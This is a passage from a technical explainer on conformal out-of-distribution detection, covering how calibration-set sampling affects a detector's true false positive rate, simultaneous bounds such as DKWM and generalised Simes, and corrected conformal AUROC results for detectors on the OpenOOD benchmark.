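### One calibration set per laboratory

The probability in this proof covers the random draws of both the new input and the calibration set, so the guarantee is called marginal. Suppose many laboratories each collect their own calibration set and use the same detector at α = 10%. Marginal validity means that their false alarm rates average at most 10%, but half of the laboratories could have a rate of 5% and the other half 15%.

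Each laboratory has one calibration set and applies it to every future input. If the calibration images happen to score low, the threshold will be too low, and the false alarm rate will stay too high however many inputs the laboratory processes. Bates and colleagues describe a company that pays for an expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector on it. The marginal guarantee describes how such detectors perform on average across researchers with different datasets, so the company learns little from it about its own detector.

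If a benchmark uses the same unlucky sample of images as its ID test set, the detector will look better than it is, because few of those images score above any given threshold.

Bates and colleagues measured how much the calibration set matters on seven anomaly-detection datasets. They repeatedly split each dataset into training, calibration and test portions, with at most 2,000 calibration rows, and used a standard procedure that aims to keep the share of normal rows among flagged rows below 20% on average. On mammography data, that share averaged 18.7%, but its 90th percentile across splits was 28.6%. On forest-cover data, the average was 9.9% and the 90th percentile was 29.7%. Some of this variation comes from the training portion, which also changed from split to split.

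The problem can get worse when a user combines p-values. Fisher's method combines the p-values of a batch into one test of whether the batch contains any OOD input, and it assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values share a calibration set, which gives any two of them a correlation of 1/(n + 2). The correlation is small for each pair, but its effect accumulates over a large batch. For large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, Bates and colleagues calculate that a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%, averaged over calibration sets. The rate is above 71.7% for the worst tenth of calibration sets.

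A laboratory would rather have a guarantee about its own calibration set. Any sample can be unrepresentative, so this guarantee cannot be certain, but a method can keep the probability of failure at or below a chosen δ. Bates and colleagues call this calibration-conditional validity. With δ = 10%, at least nine in ten laboratories have false alarm rates within the stated limit, but a laboratory cannot tell whether it is one of them.

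Even this stronger guarantee holds only on average over inputs. A false alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 could mean 50% on pictures of cats and 0% on the other nine classes. Vovk treats validity for each kind of input as a separate problem and proves that no useful method can guarantee validity for every individual input without further assumptions.

### The distribution of the true false positive rate

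The same ranking determines how much the true FPR varies between calibration sets. An input has p(x) ≤ α exactly when its score exceeds the ℓ-th highest calibration score. Vovk gives this rule for a spam filter calibrated on n legitimate emails, which classifies a message as spam if its score exceeds the ℓ-th highest score among those emails. The threshold is therefore one of the calibration scores, and its true FPR depends on where that score lies in the full ID distribution.

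For each calibration score, let U be the share of all ID inputs that score higher, which is the true FPR when that score is the threshold. If the scores have a continuous distribution, U is uniform between 0 and 1, because a random ID input has a 10% chance of scoring in the top 10%, and likewise for any other percentage. The n calibration images thus give n independent uniform numbers, whatever the detector and the images. The highest score has the smallest U, so a threshold at the ℓ-th highest score has a true FPR equal to the ℓ-th smallest of these n numbers.

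For that number to be near u, one of the n numbers must be near u, ℓ − 1 must be below it and n − ℓ above it. The probability density is therefore proportional to u^(ℓ−1) × (1 − u)^(n−ℓ), which is the density of a Beta distribution:

```
true FPR, given the calibration set  ~  Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)
mean      =  ℓ / (n + 1)
variance  =  mean × (1 − mean) / (n + 2)
```

The mean of the Beta distribution is again the marginal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes each deployment as one draw from this distribution, while marginal validity constrains only the mean. The variance is almost the same as the p(1 − p)/n of the previous section because both describe the same sampling error, but here the number of flagged images is fixed and the threshold is random, rather than the reverse.

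The result is older than conformal prediction. Vovk traces it to the 1940s, when Wilks and Tukey developed the theory of tolerance regions, ranges that should contain a given share of a population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that for any score distribution, including those that produce ties, the calibration-conditional error is no worse than a Beta distribution with mean α would give.

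With 19 calibration images and α = 5%, ℓ is 1, so the detector flags only inputs that score above all 19 images. The true FPR exceeds 10% if none of these images is in the top 10% of ID scores, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. By the same calculation, the FPR exceeds the 5% target for 38% of calibration sets and exceeds 15% for 5% of them.

### How large the spread is

For larger calibration sets, the Beta distribution gives the following ranges, each of which contains the true FPR for 90% of calibration sets:

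| Calibration images | True FPR at α = 10% | True FPR at α = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.5% to 15.2% | 0.05% to 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 8.5% to 11.6% | 0.54% to 1.57% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% to 10.5% | 0.84% to 1.17% |

Bates and colleagues note that at α = 10% with 100 calibration points, there is a "non-negligible probability" of a true FPR above 15%. Under the Beta distribution, this probability is 5.5%. With 1,600 points, they consider even an FPR above 12% very unlikely, and its probability is about 0.5%. But at α = 1%, they still find an FPR above 1.5% "quite possible" with 1,600 points, and its probability is 3.3%.

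The FPR is harder to control at the lower level because the threshold depends on fewer images. At α = 1%, only about 16 of the 1,600 calibration scores lie above the threshold, compared with 160 at α = 10%. The standard deviation of the FPR, as a fraction of α, is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration scores above the threshold. Reducing this fraction to 10% takes about 100 such scores, which requires about 1,000 calibration images at α = 10% and 10,000 at α = 1%.

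A common rule of thumb does not account for this dependence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, because at α = 10% the true error rate is then typically between 8% and 12%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the same advice and puts the probability that the rate falls in that range at about 96%. At α = 1%, the same 1,000 points leave a sizeable chance that the true rate is more than 1.5 times the nominal rate.

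At the other extreme, Ramos and colleagues consider 30 calibration points at α = 10%. The true error rate exceeds 15% with probability about 0.15, and 20% with probability about 0.04. Small tables, like some in ADBench, are closer to this case than to the image benchmarks.

### A check on house numbers

Novello and colleagues tested the Beta distribution on SVHN, the house-number photographs, which served as ID data this time. SVHN comes with more than 530,000 extra images, enough to draw many calibration sets and still approximate the whole population well. They divided the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they computed the conformal p-values of the other 520,000 or so images and recorded the share at or below 0.1.

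If each calibration set were perfect, all 53 shares would be 10%. In theory, the shares follow a Beta(1000, 9001) distribution, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The observed shares scattered around 10%, and the Beta distribution that Novello and colleagues fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones. Using 520,000 images in place of an unlimited population adds an error of about 0.04 points, so almost all of the scatter comes from the calibration sets.

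The experiment confirms the calculation more than it tests the assumptions, because all 53 sets come from one collection and exchangeability holds by construction if the division was random. It also shows that with a calibration set of 10,000, a 10% false alarm rate rarely shifts by more than 0.6 points. The Beta distribution therefore matters more for small ID samples and low false alarm rates.

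### A more cautious threshold

Since the distribution of the true FPR is known, a user can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a stricter threshold. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, do this for a detector that combines several OOD scores into one. To keep the FPR at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, they lower the p-value cut-off below α, which is equivalent to choosing a smaller ℓ. They use binary search to find the largest ℓ for which a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) variable exceeds α with probability at most δ.

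For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the rule has these effects:

| Calibration images | Usual ℓ | Chance that FPR exceeds 5% | Cautious ℓ | Chance that FPR exceeds 5% | Average FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 44% | 2 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 48% | 41 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 49% | 472 | 9% | 4.7% |

With the usual ℓ, nearly half of all laboratories exceed the false alarm rate they aimed for, even with 10,000 images, though most of those then exceed it only slightly. The cautious rule keeps that proportion below 10%, but the detector flags fewer inputs of both kinds and so misses more OOD inputs. The reduction in flags is small with 10,000 images but large with 100, where the average false alarm rate falls to 2%, less than half of what the user was willing to accept. With fewer than 45 images, the detector can't flag any inputs under this rule, because even a threshold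 set at the highest calibration score has more than a 10% chance of being too low.

A benchmark has the reverse problem. The threshold is given, k of the n ID test images score at or above it, and the reader wants an upper limit on the true FPR. Vovk points out that the two problems have nearly the same solution because the Beta and binomial distributions are linked. The ℓ-th smallest of n uniform numbers exceeds t exactly when at most ℓ − 1 of them are t or less, and that count follows a binomial distribution. The upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is therefore the value that a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution exceeds with probability δ.

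If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 images, as in the earlier example, the bound with δ = 10% is 4.5%, which is less misleading to report than zero. With 2,700 false alarms on 9,000 images, the observed rate is 30.0% and the bound is 30.6%.

A simpler formula avoids the Beta distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, the true FPR is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Vovk calls this formula "simple but somewhat crude", and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) builds on it. With 1,000 images, α = 5% and δ = 10%, it gives a limit of 8.4%, while the Beta distribution gives 5.9%. Hoeffding's inequality adds the same margin at every α, although low rates vary much less than rates near 50%. At α = 1%, the two limits are 4.4% and 1.4%.

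### Why this is not enough for a ROC curve

The Beta bound is pointwise, which means that it holds at one threshold, chosen without looking at the calibration scores. That would be enough to limit the FPR at the threshold a benchmark uses for FPR@TPR95, because the OOD images set that threshold and they are independent of the ID images. (The bound would not cover the error in the threshold itself.)

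AUROC depends on the FPR at every threshold. If a separate bound at each threshold fails with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of them fails is higher than 10%. For example, with two calibration images and δ = 10%, the bound on the true FPR is 68.4% at the higher score and 94.9% at the lower one. Each bound fails for 10% of calibration sets, but not always for the same ones, so at least one bound fails for 17% of sets. A real test set has thousands of thresholds. Neighbouring bounds tend to fail together, so the chance of at least one failure grows more slowly as thresholds are added, but it still grows.

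Users also choose thresholds after seeing the curve. The threshold with the best apparent trade-off tends to be one where the empirical FPR is low by luck, just as the winner among 20 equally good detectors tends to be a lucky one. A pointwise bound at the chosen threshold then fails with probability greater than δ. Bates and colleagues therefore construct bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously.

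## Bounds on the false positive rate that hold at every threshold

With two calibration images, at least one of the pointwise bounds of 68.4% and 94.9% fails for 17% of calibration sets instead of the intended 10%. Raising the bounds to 90% and 95% reduces this to exactly 10%. The true FPRs at the two scores are the smaller and the larger of two uniform random numbers. The smaller one exceeds 90% only if both do, which happens with probability 1%. Otherwise, a failure requires one number above 95% and the other below 90%, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.90, or 9%.

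Bates and colleagues extend this to any number n of calibration images. They show that a suitable list of n numbers is enough to bound the FPR at every threshold, then compare four ways to choose the list.

### From n numbers to every threshold

Let U(1) ≤ U(2) ≤ … ≤ U(n) be n independent uniform random numbers in increasing order, and let b(1) ≤ b(2) ≤ … ≤ b(n) be fixed numbers between 0 and 1. For a threshold τ, let f be the number of calibration scores at or above τ, so that the empirical FPR is f/n. Also set b(n + 1) = 1. The result is:

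```
If    P( U(i) ≤ b(i) for all i from 1 to n )               ≥ 1 − δ
then  P( true FPR at τ ≤ b(f + 1) for every threshold τ )  ≥ 1 − δ
```

To prove it, rank the calibration scores from highest to lowest, and let U(i) be the share of all ID inputs that score above the i-th highest. As in the previous section, these shares behave like ordered uniform numbers. For any threshold τ, exactly f calibration scores are at or above τ, so the (f + 1)-th highest is below it. Every ID input that scores at least τ therefore scores above the (f + 1)-th highest calibration score, so the true FPR at τ is at most U(f + 1), which is at most b(f + 1) if all n inequalities hold. If all n calibration scores are at or above τ, the bound is 1, which always holds.

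The proof needs only n inequalities to cover infinitely many thresholds, and the only randomness is in the draw of the calibration set. A user can therefore choose the best-looking threshold after seeing the whole curve and still rely on the bound there.

Bates and colleagues call this result Proposition 3. Their Theorem 4 is the matching result for p-values, in which b(i) replaces a conformal p-value of i/(n + 1). An ID input then has a corrected p-value of b(i) or less only if it scores above the i-th highest calibration score. This has probability U(i), which is at most b(i) if the inequalities hold. The corrected p-values are therefore calibration-conditionally valid at every level simultaneously.

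The step from f to f + 1 matters most at the left end of the ROC curve. When a detector has no false alarms on the test set, the correction function that Bates and colleagues print gives a bound of zero, but their proof requires b(1).

### Why one list serves every detector

Whether a list is valid depends only on n and δ, because the condition on the list concerns only n uniform numbers. For OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, the same list for n = 9,000 can therefore be used for every detector in the table. The detector affects only how many ID images score above each threshold. If scores can tie, the shares U(i) tend to be smaller than uniform numbers, so the bound is more cautious but still valid.

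Exchangeability was enough to prove the marginal guarantee that p-values are valid on average. This result needs the stronger assumption that the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise the shares U(i) need not behave like independent uniform numbers.

Many lists of bounds satisfy the condition. Lowering the bound at one rank uses up some of the allowed failure probability, so the bounds at other ranks generally have to rise. The four choices differ in the ranks at which their bounds are tight.

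### A constant margin

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKWM) inequality limits the largest gap between an empirical distribution and the true one. It adds the same margin at every rank, up to a maximum of 1:

```
b(i) = i/n + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )
```

With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The 2 inside the logarithm is there because the bound covers gaps in both directions. An upper bound only has to cover one, so ln(1/δ) would be enough and the margin would be 3.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin at a single threshold chosen in advance. Covering all thresholds therefore doesn't widen the margin, but only because Hoeffding's margin was already loose.

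Like Hoeffding's, this constant margin is larger than necessary at low FPRs. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 images, the bound on its FPR is still 4.0%. (Bates and colleagues put this value above 10%, but their formula gives 4.0%.) A test at the 1% level therefore could not flag any input, however strange, without more than 15,000 calibration images.

### A bound that is tight near zero

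The generalised Simes bound puts most of its precision at low FPRs. C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a, and k is a whole number that the user picks:

```
b(i) = 1 − [ δ × C(n + 1 − i, k) / C(n, k) ]^(1/k)
```

The formula follows from counting groups of k draws. If the bound fails at rank i, then U(i) and all the larger draws exceed b(i). These n + 1 − i draws form C(n + 1 − i, k) groups of k. Each of the C(n, k) groups among all n draws lies entirely above b(i) with probability (1 − b(i))^k, so the expected number of such groups is C(n, k) × (1 − b(i))^k. The formula sets this expected number to δ × C(n + 1 − i, k). By Markov's inequality, the count reaches 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, so the bound at rank i fails with probability at most δ.

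This argument covers only one rank at a time, but the generalised Simes inequality (Sarkar, 2008) covers all ranks together. With these numbers, the chance of a failure at one or more ranks is at most δ. For independent uniform draws it is exactly δ, and the two-image example above is the case n = 2 and k = 1.

A larger k lowers b(1) = 1 − δ^(1/k) but raises the bound at other small ranks. Sarkar had small values of k in mind, but Bates and colleagues use k = n/2, which worked well in their experiments. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, b(1) is then 0.46%, almost nine times smaller than the DKWM value. When they simulated 100 sets of 1,000 uniform numbers, relatively few sets crossed the Simes curve, all at low ranks.

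The drawback is that the bound is trivial at high FPRs. From rank 502 on, fewer than 500 draws remain, so there are no groups of 500 to count and the bound is 1. This hardly matters in a hypothesis test, because an input with a p-value above one half would not be flagged anyway, but it means the bound gives no information about the right half of a ROC curve.

### A margin that follows the standard error

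The asymptotic bound uses a fixed multiple c of the FPR's estimated standard error as its margin, again up to a maximum of 1:

```
b(i) = i/n + c × √( (i/n) × (1 − i/n) / n )

c = [ −ln(−ln(1 − δ)) + 2 ln ln n + ½ ln ln ln n − ½ ln π ] / √(2 ln ln n)
```

The formula for c comes from a limit theorem by Eicker (1979) about the largest standardised error over all thresholds. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, c is 2.99. A pointwise bound with the same δ needs a margin of about 1.3 standard errors, so covering every threshold slightly more than doubles the margin. The value of c grows very slowly with the sample size, to 3.09 for 10,000 images and 3.23 for a million.

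The theorem guarantees the bound only as the number of images approaches infinity, so the failure probability could exceed δ for any actual test set. Novello and colleagues therefore chose their correction from the other three, which they describe as having finite-sample guarantees.

### Combining two bounds by simulation

The Monte Carlo bound takes the smaller of the Simes and asymptotic bounds at each rank and uses simulation to check how often the combination fails. It keeps δ for the Simes part but replaces it in the asymptotic part by an adjustable number δ̂. The procedure is:

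1. Compute the Simes bounds for n and δ, with k = n/2.
2. Pick a trial value of δ̂, compute the asymptotic bounds with it, and take the smaller of the two bounds at each rank.
3. For FPRs above one half, replace the curve with a straight line that continues it at the same slope.
4. Simulate many sets of n uniform numbers, sort each set, and count the share of sets in which at least one number exceeds its bound.
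5. If the share is above δ, lower δ̂, which raises the asymptotic curve. If the share is below δ, raise δ̂. Halve the search interval each time, and stop when the share is as close to δ as possible without exceeding it.

The bound is a straight line above one half because precision there is of little use in a test. Giving up that precision leaves more of the failure probability for the lower half, where the bound can be slightly tighter. The simulation needs no images and takes a few seconds on a personal computer for δ = 10% and n up to 10,000.

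The search has to be for the largest δ̂ that works, because a smaller δ̂ gives a looser curve under the formula of Bates and colleagues. Their text says they look for the smallest.

The finite-sample guarantee is also only approximate. The Simes bound already fails with probability exactly δ, so a curve that is lower at any rank must fail more often. With a perfect simulation, the search would return the Simes bound, so any improvement depends on simulation error. Computing the Simes part with a slightly smaller failure probability fixes this. Using 9% instead of 10% raises b(1) only from 0.46% to 0.48% and leaves 1% for failures of the other curve.

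### The bounds with 1,000 images

The table applies the formulas to n = 1,000 and δ = 10%. With f false alarms, the relevant rank is f + 1, so the rows correspond to ranks 1, 25, 101 and 500. The table also includes the pointwise bound from the previous section for comparison.

| False alarms | Empirical FPR | Pointwise | DKWM | Simes | Asymptotic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.23% | 4.0% | 0.46% | 0.40% |
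| 24 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| 499 | 49.9% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 74.6% | 54.7% |

When the empirical FPR is near zero, the Simes and asymptotic bounds are about a tenth of the DKWM bound. At an empirical FPR of 50%, the order reverses, and DKWM adds 4 percentage points to the empirical rate while Simes adds almost 25.

The Simes bound is the lowest of the three simultaneous bounds from 1 to 39 false alarms, or up to an empirical FPR of about 4%. The asymptotic bound is lowest from about 4% to 21%, and the DKWM bound is lowest from about 21% to 79%. Only the Simes and DKWM guarantees are exact for any n. If the choice is limited to those two, the switch from Simes to DKWM comes at about 9%.

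In the plots by Bates and colleagues, the Monte Carlo curve is indistinguishable from the Simes curve at very low FPRs and close to the asymptotic curve at higher FPRs, so it avoids the worst weakness of each of the others. Novello and colleagues chose the Monte Carlo bound because they found it tighter than Simes and DKWM.

The best bound depends on which FPRs matter. A bank that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of the transactions it screens needs a bound that is tight near zero, so Simes or Monte Carlo suits it. FPR@TPR95 is often much higher, between 34% and 64% for the CIFAR-10 detectors tabulated earlier. In that range, the plain DKWM margin is slightly smaller than the asymptotic one, and the one-sided version with ln(1/δ) is smaller still. A bound that is very loose over half of the curve is a poor choice for AUROC, even if it is tight near zero.

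### What more images buy

With more calibration images, the DKWM and asymptotic bounds approach the empirical FPR. The Simes bound with k = n/2 does not. These are the bounds for an empirical FPR of 10%, with δ = 10%:

| Calibration images | DKWM | Simes | Asymptotic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| 1,000 | 14.0% | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| 10,000 | 11.2% | 13.9% | 10.9% |

The Simes bound is the tightest of the three with 100 images and by far the loosest with 10,000. Even with unlimited images, it would be 13.9% for an FPR of 10% and 75% for an FPR of 50%, because k grows in proportion to n, which keeps b(1) close to zero but fixes the shape of the rest of the curve.

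Bates and colleagues also measure how conservative each correction is by the false alarm rate that results. Flagging every input whose corrected p-value is at most 5% is the same as using a stricter cut-off on the uncorrected p-values. With 1,000 images, that cut-off is 1.1% for DKWM and 3.3% for both Simes and the asymptotic bound. With 10,000 images, it is 3.8% for DKWM, 3.6% for Simes and 4.4% for the asymptotic bound. With more images, the DKWM and asymptotic cut-offs eventually reach 5%, while the Simes cut-off never exceeds 3.6%.

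Bates and colleagues state that the loss for the asymptotic bound shrinks at a rate of (ln ln n)/n, but their exact expression for the cut-off implies a slower rate. By that expression, the loss is roughly c × √(α(1 − α)/n), which shrinks about as slowly as a standard error.

At the lowest FPRs, the ranking is different. The smallest nonzero FPR measurable with n test images is 1/n. With 1,000 images, b(1) is 40 times 1/n for DKWM, 4.6 times for Simes and 4.0 times for the asymptotic bound. With a million images, the factor for DKWM is more than 1,200, while the other two have barely changed. This difference matters when a user tests many inputs at once and wants few or no false alarms in total, because only extremely small p-values then count.

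Bates and colleagues also tried a straight-line bound, based on a formula by Dempster (1959) for the exact probability that an empirical distribution crosses a line. They compared it with the DKWM and Simes bounds for p-values up to 5% and calibration sets of 300 to 10,000 points. Simes was the tightest except with 10,000 calibration points, where DKWM was tighter for p-values above 3%.

### False alarms in a finite batch

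The share of false alarms in a batch of m inputs varies around the true FPR, and a laboratory that tests one batch may care more about this share than about the true FPR. Gazin and colleagues derive bounds for the share from the joint distribution of the batch's p-values.

The p-values of m ID inputs behave like draws from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls of different colours, one for each possible p-value. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so colours that have come up before become more likely. The p-values follow this pattern because the calibration scores divide the range of scores into n + 1 gaps, and the score of a new ID input is equally likely to land in any of them. Once one score has landed in a gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score is twice as likely to land there as in any other given gap.

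With 19 calibration images, for example, a new ID image scores above all of them with probability 1/20, or 5%. If the first new image does so, the probability that the second does too rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Two false alarms in a row are evidence that the calibration set happened to contain too few high scores.

The urn depends only on n and m, so the same calculation applies to every detector. Gazin and colleagues use it to prove an inequality similar to DKWM. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of ID inputs in the batch with a p-value of at most t exceeds t by no more than a constant margin, for all t at once. The margin depends on an effective sample size of n × m/(n + m), which is always smaller than both n and m. With n = m = 1,000, the effective size is 500, and for δ = 10% the margin is 6.2 points. As the batch grows without limit with n fixed, the share of false alarms approaches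 the true FPR, and the margin falls to the 3.4 points of the one-sided DKWM bound.

The batch version requires only exchangeable scores without ties, so it covers detectors trained on the calibration and test inputs together, as long as training does not distinguish between the two sets. The FPR bounds above do not apply to such detectors because their scores are not independent.

### Bounds on the share of false discoveries

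The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of flagged inputs that are ID. If someone investigates every flagged input, it is the share of investigations that are wasted. The FDP has the same numerator as the share of the batch's ID inputs that are flagged, but its denominator is the number of flagged inputs.

The FDP depends strongly on how common OOD inputs are. In a batch of 900 ID and 100 OOD inputs, a detector with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 80% would flag 45 ID inputs and 80 OOD inputs, for an FDP of 45/125, or 36%. In a batch of 990 ID and 10 OOD inputs, the same detector, with the same FPR and TPR, would flag about 50 ID inputs and 8 OOD inputs, for an FDP of 86%.

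Gazin and colleagues bound the FDP by dividing their limit on the number of false alarms by the number of flagged inputs. The constant margin is a serious drawback here, because users choose thresholds at which few ID inputs are flagged. With 100 calibration inputs, a batch of 100 and δ = 10%, the margin is about 19 percentage points. At a p-value cut-off of 5%, where at most 5 false alarms are expected, the bound allows 24. If the detector flagged 30 inputs, the user could be confident only that at least 6 were OOD.

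In May 2026, Song, Jin and Candès published a tighter method in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They simulate batches of p-values from the p-values' exact joint distribution. For each batch, they compute the share of p-values at or below each t, subtract t, and divide by √(t(1 − t)), which is proportional to the standard error for an independent sample. They record the largest result over all t. The (1 − δ) quantile of these maxima sets the margin, which is small near t = 0, like that of the asymptotic bound.

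One version of the method considers only t between 0.01 and 0.99, because the largest standardised errors tend to occur at extremely small t, where they would inflate the margin everywhere else. Song and colleagues also add one infinite value to the simulated maxima before taking the quantile. This makes the guarantee exact for any number of simulations, with a coverage probability between 1 − δ and 1 − δ + 1/(B + 1) for B simulated batches. Adding an infinite value would also work with simulated uniform numbers, and would give an FPR bound that, unlike the Monte Carlo bound, does not depend on simulation error.

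Their first FDP bound counts possible false alarms as if the whole batch were ID, which is too pessimistic if many inputs are OOD. They improve it by estimating an upper limit on the number of ID inputs, as Gazin and colleagues do. They also use the fact that a looser threshold flags every input that a stricter one does. If at least 30 of the 40 inputs flagged at a strict threshold must be OOD, then at least 30 of the 60 flagged at a looser threshold must be too, even if the bound calculated directly at that threshold is weaker.

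Song and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of drugs and their biological targets, where a "discovery" is a drug-target pair predicted to bind strongly. Their bounds stayed above the true FDP across thresholds and were substantially lower than a bound adapted from the 2024 inequality.

An FDP bound applies to one batch, and the user can choose the threshold after seeing the results. It is less useful for grading detectors on a benchmark, because the FDP depends on how many ID and OOD images the curators include. Doubling the number of OOD images would lower the FDP of every detector that flags any of them, without making any detector better. The FPR does not depend on that mix. It is also the horizontal axis of the ROC curve, so a bound on it can be used to bound AUROC.

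## Conformal AUROC and conformal FPR: definition and benchmark results

With probability 1 − δ, the bounds b(1), …, b(n) limit the true FPR at every threshold at once. Novello and colleagues use these bounds to correct the metrics that benchmarks report, which gives the conformal FPR, the conformal AUROC and the conformal FPR@TPR95. Computing them requires only the scores that a benchmark run already produces.

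### The three metrics

Let h be the function that replaces an empirical FPR with its upper bound. If f of the n ID test images score at or above a threshold, the empirical FPR is f/n and h(f/n) is b(f + 1). The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Compute the empirical FPR at every threshold on the ID test set.
2. Apply h to each of these values. The results are the conformal FPRs.
3. Redraw the ROC curve with the conformal FPR on the horizontal axis and the ordinary TPR on the vertical axis. The area under this curve is the conformal AUROC.
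4. For the conformal FPR@TPR95, find the usual threshold, read off the empirical FPR there, and apply h to that single value.

The correction raises the FPR at every point of the ROC curve and leaves the TPR unchanged, so the area under the curve shrinks. The corrected curve starts at an FPR of b(1) instead of 0, because even a threshold that no ID image reaches has a conformal FPR of b(1). The region to the left of that point adds nothing to the area.

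Novello and colleagues illustrate this with house numbers (SVHN) as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They draw one ROC curve, which is close to the true curve, using all 530,000-plus extra house-number images. They draw another using 1,000 calibration images, and then correct it. The corrected curve is always to the right of the uncorrected one and, with probability at least 1 − δ, also to the right of the true one.

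### AUROC as an average of false positive rates

The effect of h on AUROC is easier to see if AUROC is written as an average. Take one OOD test image and set the threshold at its score. The empirical FPR there is the share of ID images that score at least as high. If there are no ties, the rest of the ID images are the ones that this OOD image outscores. Averaging that remaining share over all m OOD images gives the share of correctly ordered pairs, which is the AUROC:

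```
AUROC           = 1 − average of FPR(s)        over the OOD test scores s
conformal AUROC = 1 − average of h( FPR(s) )   over the OOD test scores s
```

The correction to AUROC is therefore the average margin that h adds, taken over the thresholds at which the OOD images happen to lie. If h is a valid bound at all of these thresholds, the conformal AUROC can't exceed the value that the detector would get with the same OOD images and unlimited ID images. (The correction does nothing about the choice of OOD images, which the next section takes up.)

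The table shows the earlier nine-score example, which has five ID images, corrected with the generalised Simes bound (k = 2, δ = 10%). The last column shows the correction with the DKWM bound, also at δ = 10%, if the same empirical FPRs had come from 1,000 ID images.

| OOD score | Empirical FPR | Corrected, 5 ID images | Corrected, 1,000 ID images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0% | 68.4% | 4.0% |
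| 0.40 | 20% | 75.5% | 24.0% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 75.5% | 24.0% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Average | 20% | 75.5% | 24.0% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The average empirical FPR is 20%, which gives the AUROC of 0.80 found earlier by counting pairs. With five ID images, the conformal AUROC is 0.24, because five images are too few to rule out that the detector is worse than random scoring. With 1,000 images, the conformal correction lowers the AUROC by only 0.04.

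In this example, the FPR@TPR95 threshold is 0.10, so the empirical value of 40% becomes 82.7% with five ID images and 44.0% with 1,000.

### Results on OpenOOD

Novello and colleagues recomputed the OpenOOD results for 18 detectors. Each detector works on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used the Monte Carlo bound, with δ = 1% in the main results and δ = 5% in an appendix. These are five of the detectors on the near-OOD group of CIFAR-10, in percent:

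| Detector | AUROC | Conformal, δ = 5% | Conformal, δ = 1% | FPR@TPR95 | Conformal, δ = 5% | Conformal, δ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.70 | 89.87 | 89.69 | 34.54 | 36.27 | 36.65 |
| Maximum softmax | 87.68 | 86.76 | 86.56 | 53.57 | 55.39 | 55.80 |
| Energy | 86.93 | 86.08 | 85.90 | 67.54 | 69.36 | 69.77 |
| ReAct | 86.47 | 85.60 | 85.41 | 71.56 | 73.38 | 73.78 |
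| Gram | 52.63 | 51.04 | 50.69 | 93.52 | 95.34 | 95.75 |

(Gram compares the correlations between a network's internal activations with those it shows on training images.)

The nearest-neighbour detector loses about one point of AUROC at δ = 1%. Most of that is the price of having a guarantee at all, since relaxing δ to 5% recovers only 0.18 points. Across all 18 detectors, the AUROC corrections fall in these ranges:

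| OOD group | Points lost, δ = 5% | Points lost, δ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.83 to 1.59 | 1.01 to 1.94 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.69 to 1.46 | 0.84 to 1.79 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 1.20 to 1.64 | 1.46 to 2.01 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 1.10 to 1.50 | 1.34 to 1.84 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 1.05 to 1.59 | 1.40 to 1.83 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.57 to 1.54 | 1.12 to 1.88 |

Weak detectors generally lose more because the margin is smallest when the FPR is near zero, which is where a good detector places most OOD images. On CIFAR-10's near group, Gram is barely better than chance and loses almost twice as much as nearest neighbours. But detectors of similar quality lose similar amounts. The nine best detectors on that group lose between 1.01 and 1.25 points.

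The correction therefore rarely changes the order. Eighteen detectors form 153 pairs, so the six OOD groups contain 918 comparisons in total. Ties aside, only three of them come out differently at δ = 1%:

- On ImageNet-200's far group, OpenMax leads maximum softmax by 90.41 to 90.20 before the correction and trails it by 88.77 to 88.83 afterwards. (OpenMax is an older method that adds an "unknown" class to the classifier's output.)
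- On ImageNet-200's near group, OpenMax leads ODIN, which modifies the softmax score, by 0.08 points before the correction and trails it by 0.03 afterwards.
- On CIFAR-100's far group, the energy score leads ASH, which prunes the network's activations, by 0.01 points before the correction and trails it by 0.04 afterwards.

At δ = 5%, only the swap between energy and ASH remains.

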